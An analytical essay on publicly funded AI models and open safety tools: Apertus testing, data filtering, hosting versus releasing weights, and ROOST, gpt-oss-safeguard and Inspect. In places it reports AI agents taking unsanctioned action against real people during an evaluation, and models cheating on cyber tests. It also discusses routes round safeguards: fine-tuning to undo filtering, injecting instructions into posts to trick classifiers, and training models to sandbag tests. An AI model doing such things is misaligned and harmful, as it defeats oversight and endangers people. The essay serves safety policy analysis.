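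The Swiss team ran a small test of this kind, checking Apertus for weapons knowledge with its refusals bypassed. The model named some worrying ingredients and gave fragments of instructions that a layperson might find credible, but none was complete or specific enough to be more useful than other sources people could reach quickly. When the testers described procedures that experts recognise as dangerous, the model gave generic safety warnings without identifying the procedures' use in weapons.

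The approach was sensible, but the developers were checking their own work. They made spot checks by hand, focused on weapons that could be made at home, and assumed a moderately sophisticated user. They do not mention training the model on hazardous material before testing it, as a better-equipped attacker might. Even so, Apertus would probably pass a full test, because much stronger open models are already available. A public model as capable as Kimi K3 would need more thorough testing.

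EU law requires developers of systemic-risk models to run, and therefore pay for, their own evaluations. It does not require such tests for a model like Apertus, and Amodei's exemption for less capable academic models would probably cover it too. When the British and American institutes tested K3, governments provided testers whose income did not depend on the developer. That arrangement suits publicly funded models, since the funder can insist on outside tests before it allows publication. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main training run used about 6 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Setting aside one per cent would give testers 60,000 hours, though the specialists' time might well cost more than the computing.

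### Open training data, and filtering it

Outsiders who have a model's training data can investigate why it behaves as it does. Apertus is a good example. Its developers used a training method that skips some tokens when correcting the model, so that it does not learn long passages word for word. To check, they planted old books in the training data and prompted the model with extracts. It closely reproduced only 22 of 10,672 passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. By searching the training data, the developers found that it included other copies of these works from the web, with different line breaks. The method had skipped different tokens in each copy, so the model could piece together the whole text.

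That was a copyright problem, but a similar search could show whether a model was trained on a manual on growing viruses. Outside auditors have already started checking the documentation of training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) assesses the public summary of the training data, giving the document 87 per cent for transparency but its general-information section only 48 per cent for clarity.

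An open corpus usually helps an attacker less than open weights do, since the attacker still has to pay for the training. Developers can also filter a corpus before training on it. The Apertus team removed personal information, toxic text and pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, but none of those filters was aimed at weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a filter for text related to biological threats. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, they flagged documents containing words or phrases from a list of suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to choose which of those to remove.

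The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This is the most encouraging result so far for open weights, because users can't unlock knowledge the model never learned.

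Filtering has limits, some of which the researchers stressed. A filtered model could still use hazardous information from a prompt or a search tool. The models were small, and a larger one might work out some of what it had not read. The questions also measured knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon. The attack also takes little compute. By the formula above, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly a day on one modern GPU. The hard part for an attacker is collecting the text, so filtering protects less if somebody else publishes a convenient collection.

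### Hazardous biological data

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, but anyone can download such genomes from public databases. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues trained the model further on 110 viruses that infect humans and recovered some of the missing ability. Restricting access to the genomes now would do little, and would obstruct the many scientists who use them for vaccines and diagnosis.

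Producers of new experimental data can still decide who sees it. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, proposes a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay open, with controls on a narrow class of results, such as measurements linking changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Scientists could apply to work with the most sensitive data in secure computing environments.

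This is the only kind of dataset through which public money could directly add a dangerous capability, and a small model may be enough to exploit it. Governments and charities pay for much of this research, so they can make controlled access a condition of a grant. Controlled access would burden legitimate researchers, particularly those at institutions too poor or too little known to pass the vetting easily. That burden is easier to justify for a commons with access rules than for a public good, because such a commons was never meant to be open to everyone.

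Filtering has a similar drawback. A health ministry might want a model with knowledge of dangerous viruses, and a filtered one would be of little use to it. Modular training might avoid this problem by steering hazardous knowledge into a separate part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the rest and keep the complete version for vetted users. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried something close to this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using Wikipedia's biology articles and a very small model. After they deleted the relevant parameters, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

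In his July statement, Amodei cited more recent work on modular training by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio as a promising way to make open weights safer, but he gave no results. A public developer considering the method would need to know whether it works in large models, where knowledge of dangerous viruses overlaps with ordinary medicine, and whether an attacker could train a replacement for the removed part.

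### A public frontier model, hosted or released

Some people want governments to go much further than Apertus. *An Airbus for AI* proposes forming a frontier laboratory from existing national laboratories and national champions. Public AI, a nonprofit that gives the public access to models built by public institutions, features the proposal. Governments are also paying for computing power without building models themselves. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reports that Britain will fund access to computers for open-source developers.

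A public frontier laboratory that published its weights would carry the full proliferation risk. If its model were ahead of existing open models, publishing it would also take away the months that defenders now have to prepare. The laboratory might be more willing than a private one to wait for test results, since it would have no investors to satisfy, but ministers who had paid for a national model would want to launch it.

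The laboratory could instead keep the weights and offer the model as a hosted service, free or at cost, which would give it the same controls over misuse as a closed developer. Much of the infrastructure already exists. CSCS runs such a service for Swiss academics, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* describes the nonprofit as the official international host of Apertus 1.5. Both serve a model whose weights are also public, so hosting is currently a convenience and doesn't protect against a determined attacker. Public AI lets people use the smaller model without logging in, which is reasonable for Apertus but would be reckless for a model that could find serious software flaws.

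Advocates of openness have good reasons to dislike this compromise. Martin Jaggi, a leader of Apertus, told EPFL that the aim was a model anyone could build on "without asking permission". The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents in-house, and a newsroom in Basel runs it locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts. With a hosted model, both would have to send their material to someone else's computers. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* reports at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions, including work on Southeast Asian languages in Singapore. A host could offer some customisation, but it would decide what to allow, and a later government could change the rules or stop paying for the servers.

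A hosted model can still be audited, because the operator can publish the training data and let approved researchers examine the weights on its premises. Hosting requires good security, since theft of the weights would in effect be a public release. Hosted models are easier to correct than released ones. The Swiss AI Initiative handles requests to delete personal data by updating its filters and issuing new weights, but it can only advise users to download these updates every six months.

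The advantages of releasing a model like Apertus clearly outweigh the small added risk. A laboratory with a public model near the frontier could host it first and publish the weights once open models of similar ability were common. At the recent pace of open models, users who needed their own copy might wait about half a year.

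## Open safety tools as a safe kind of openness

Public money can also pay for safeguards. Open safety tools are freely available software, classifiers and tests for finding, measuring or blocking harmful content or model behaviour. Supporters think developers can publish these without the worries about open weights, because a spam filter helps an attacker much less than a capable model does. They are mostly right, although some of the most useful tools depend on parts their owners keep private.

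### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) launched at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, the day before Current AI. It grew out of research at Columbia University. In its launch release, ROOST (2025) reported more than $27 million in funding for its first four years. A week later, Columbia SIPA (2025), the university's school of international affairs, put the sum at over $28 million. The founding partners include former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, Discord, OpenAI, Roblox and the Knight Foundation. Google, the AI Collaborative and the McGovern Foundation backed both ROOST and Current AI.

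ROOST has about a fifteenth of Current AI's money but had more finished software by late 2026, partly because it started from products that already worked. Discord donated Osprey, a system it had built to fight spam and abuse on its chat service. ROOST bought the technology behind Coop, a console for reviewing reported posts, from the startup Cove and spent months rewriting it so that anyone could run it. Osprey reached version 1.0 in early 2026 and Coop in June.

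Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, which handles more than 50 million events a day, according to Shen in *Osprey 1.1.0*. Kyodo, a small messaging platform, uses Coop. ROOST also runs a community around open safety models, and its roadmap lists contributions from OpenAI, Mistral, Roblox and Mila, among others.

### What happens to a reported post

Suppose a new account on a social network posts a link to a T-shirt shop. The network sends Osprey a record of the post, and Osprey checks it against rules that the network's staff have written. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes a rule of about 20 lines that labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and links to a known spam domain. Osprey sends the verdict to Bluesky's servers, which act on it through Bluesky's own moderation console. Analysts can then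 search for other accounts at the same internet address and write another rule.

If the post breaks no rule, a user may still report it, for example as hate speech. A network that runs Coop forwards the report to it, and Coop opens a job and tries its routing rules in order. In an example from ROOST's documentation, hate speech reports go to one queue, posts in Spanish to another and everything else to a default queue. A Spanish post reported as hate speech would go to the hate speech queue, because that rule comes first.

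A moderator who opens the job sees the post, its author's account and the network's policy. ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement* describes several Coop settings for protecting reviewers, including one that blurs images until the moderator points at them. The moderator can close the job, move it to another queue or choose an action such as deletion. Coop sends the decision back to the network, whose own software removes the post. Reports of child sexual abuse material skip the routing rules and go to a special queue, from which moderators can report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such cases.

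Osprey and Coop do not yet pass cases to each other. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes a future version in which Coop's reviewers see what Osprey has flagged, and the reviewers' decisions improve Osprey's rules. For now, a network's operators have to connect the two tools themselves if they want to use both.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

Osprey's rules work well for things a programmer can specify, such as the age of an account. It is harder to write a rule that distinguishes a threat from a joke. In October 2025, after months of work with ROOST, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weights models that make this kind of judgement. The operator supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a judgement and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

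An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples which content breaks a policy, so developers have to retrain it if the policy changes. An operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy instead, and can read the model's reasoning to see which passage it misapplied. However, OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented content, including misstatements of the policy.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they derive from, and with OpenAI's general models of the time. The first column below shows how often a model judged a text correctly under every one of several policies at once. The other two columns use public datasets and give F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that really break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

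F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Every policy correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss 120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss 20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

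A score of 46.3 per cent understates how accurate the model is on each policy, because one mistake on any policy counts as a failure. With five policies and independent mistakes, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time. An operator with several policies should still expect frequent mistakes and keep human reviewers.

OpenAI states two limits of the models. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them, particularly on complex risks. The models are also slow and expensive to run on everything people post, so OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines.

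The report's other tests suggest a further weakness. OpenAI checked whether a user's message could trick the models into saying a phrase that their instructions forbade. The larger model resisted in 73 per cent of cases and the smaller in 51 per cent. OpenAI was testing the models as chatbots, but someone might try the same trick on a classifier by putting instructions for it in a post.

### Inspect

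The tools above deal with what people post or what a model writes. Inspect measures what a model can do, so it is much closer to what critics of the Paris summit wanted. The UK's AI Security Institute released it as open source in May 2024, nine months before the summit.

An Inspect test has three parts. The dataset holds the questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for marking. The solver is the procedure the model follows, which may be a single reply or a long series of steps with tools. The scorer marks the result. UK AISI's *Inspect* gives the example of a test of whether a model can track what people believe. In one question, Noah leaves a patio where a sweater is in a bucket, and Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to identify where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. A second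 model acts as scorer and checks the final answer against the correct one, "pantry".

A test of hacking ability can use the same structure, with a vulnerable computer system in place of the story and a solver that lets the model run commands. It also needs a sealed environment. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its *Engineering Playbook*, published that June, covers how to run and isolate tests. This could help less experienced testers avoid some accidents, though the incident shows that experienced testers have them too.

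Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, which measures how well AI systems work on their own, built its testing platform on top of Inspect. UK AISI reports that other government institutions also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code to it. The London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests.

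### Why supporters think these tools are safe to share

The marginal risk of publishing Coop, Osprey or Inspect is very small. Coop contains a set of queues and a form for reporting crimes, which are of little use to an attacker. A spammer who reads Osprey's code learns how a network can write rules, but not which rules it has written. A malicious developer could use Inspect to measure progress on a harmful model, but could also write cruder tests without it.

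The benefit to small organisations is easier to see. In *ROOST*, an article written for Mozilla at the time of the launch, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, and Ayah Bdeir, who now runs Current AI, argued that startups, nonprofits and governments lack basic safety tools that large technology companies have. Mozilla had given a seed grant to the research that became ROOST, so they were praising something they had helped to start. In *Launching ROOST*, a letter by François, ROOST's first president, Bluesky's staff said that matching an established network's protections would take hundreds of tools and millions of dollars. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also supported the project as a way to get such tools to services of every size.

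Kyodo is the best example so far. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), the platform pays $260 a month to run Coop, 60 per cent less than the alternatives would cost, and in the first two weeks caught 19 threats to children that it would otherwise have missed. The example shows that a small team can run Coop, but ROOST chose it and published the figures, so it doesn't show how well a typical small team would do with the tool.

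Supporters also value outside scrutiny. Discord's *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety* argues that a tool improves when more teams test it, and Discord has accordingly brought the community's version of Osprey back into its own service. But scrutiny of code doesn't show how accurate a detector is, and ROOST did not launch an independent study of tools for detecting child abuse material until November 2026.

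Inspect's main advantage is that it makes test results easier to compare. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute when it released the framework, said that collaboration on testing needed "a shared, accessible approach" (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*). The estimates of how far open models lag in cyber capabilities illustrate this need, since they came from different tests and disagree. But two laboratories running identical code can still get different results. UK AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability, so testers also have to agree on that limit.

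Surman and Bdeir used ROOST to argue for openness in AI more broadly. They cited a letter that Mozilla and Columbia organised before the Bletchley summit, which called openness in AI safety "an antidote not a poison", and they welcomed the Paris summit as a turn away from proposals to limit open-source AI. ROOST is weak evidence for this broader argument, because a free moderation console can be entirely safe to publish even if the weights of a frontier model are not. The July 2026 open letter's claim that open weights help people build safeguards, which Amodei doubted, needs separate evidence.

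### Objections to the argument

Osprey and Coop moderate posts, which is a different problem from the dangers of frontier models. Catching T-shirt spam does not show whether a model can help make a virus, and ROOST's roadmap concerns harms such as child abuse, hate speech and grooming. The methods carry over to frontier models better than the products do. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check its own models' output on biology, and Inspect was meant for frontier models from the start. In Paris, Amodei had asked governments to help measure the dangers of these models, and Inspect helps with that. ROOST mostly meets a different need, which is no reason to oppose it, but its funders should not count it as work on severe risks.

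A filter also protects people only where an operator chooses to run it. OpenAI lets developers decide "how, if at all" to use the judgements of gpt-oss-safeguard, and a criminal who has downloaded Kimi K3 will run it without a filter. The effects of filtering a model's training data remain in the downloaded copy, though UK AISI reported in October 2026 that further training might undo them in protein models.

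Open filters reduce some of the harm from open weights, because many harms have to pass through somebody else's system. A fraudster can run any model at home but still has to reach victims, and a messaging platform can use a filter to check the messages, whatever model wrote them. This works for scams, spam and the sharing of abusive images. This check can't stop someone from asking a downloaded model for help with a pathogen, because no platform stands in between. Open filters therefore do little about the cases that worry safety researchers most.

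Some safety tools are themselves open-weights models. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training gpt-oss, its general open model. Anyone can use gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but it is sometimes slightly less safe in that role than gpt-oss. On difficult requests for help with non-violent crime, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model avoided unsafe answers 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for the gpt-oss model of the same size.

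OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data in the extra training, so it concluded that its earlier worst-case tests of gpt-oss still applied. That is reasonable, and the marginal risk is close to nothing because criminals could already download gpt-oss. The same reasoning would fail for a classifier built on a stronger, unreleased model. That classifier would need the same pre-release testing as any other model, because calling it a safety tool would not make its weights safer.

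Published tests pose a different problem because they become less reliable over time. A model trained on the questions, whether deliberately or because they were on the web, can score well without having the ability being tested. A developer who wants a dangerous model to look harmless can study the test and train the model to fail it. The model may also cheat without the developer's help, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

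Testers can respond by publishing the method and withholding some of the questions. Inspect suits this because it keeps the dataset separate from the software that runs it. OpenAI similarly reported results from an internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard alongside two public ones. The scores of the six models in its table fall within about six points of each other on each public test but are spread over twenty points on the internal one. This may simply mean that the internal test is harder, but outsiders cannot check because the test is private.

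### What needs restricted sharing

Osprey, Coop and Inspect are safe to publish in full, and so is a classifier whose underlying model is already public. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) reports that the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry in November 2026. Coop is also a public good in the economist's sense, which is unusual for things given that label.

The information that such software uses often needs more protection than the software itself. Anyone who knows Bluesky's T-shirt rule can evade it by registering a new domain or waiting until an account is older. Bluesky could accept the risk of letting ROOST describe that rule, but a network should keep most of its current rules private. Questions and answers for tests of dangerous capabilities should also be shared only with vetted testers, because publishing them could make the tests invalid and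 some of the answers could be hazardous.

Detectors of child abuse material are the clearest case for restricting access to a safety tool. Coop can compare an uploaded image with lists of digital fingerprints of known material, but a platform needs credentials from the organisations that hold the lists, according to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*. Google's free detector for previously unidentified material requires approval. OpenAI released another in November 2026, free to organisations it approves. An offender with a private copy of such a detector could keep altering an image until it passed, without anyone noticing the attempts.

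To get OpenAI's detector, an organisation must be able to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says Coop is the only free tool that does both, so the open software helps small platforms qualify for the restricted detector. This seems a good way to run a commons with rules about access, but it leaves small platforms dependent on OpenAI and Google for approval, a kind of dependence ROOST had hoped to free them from.
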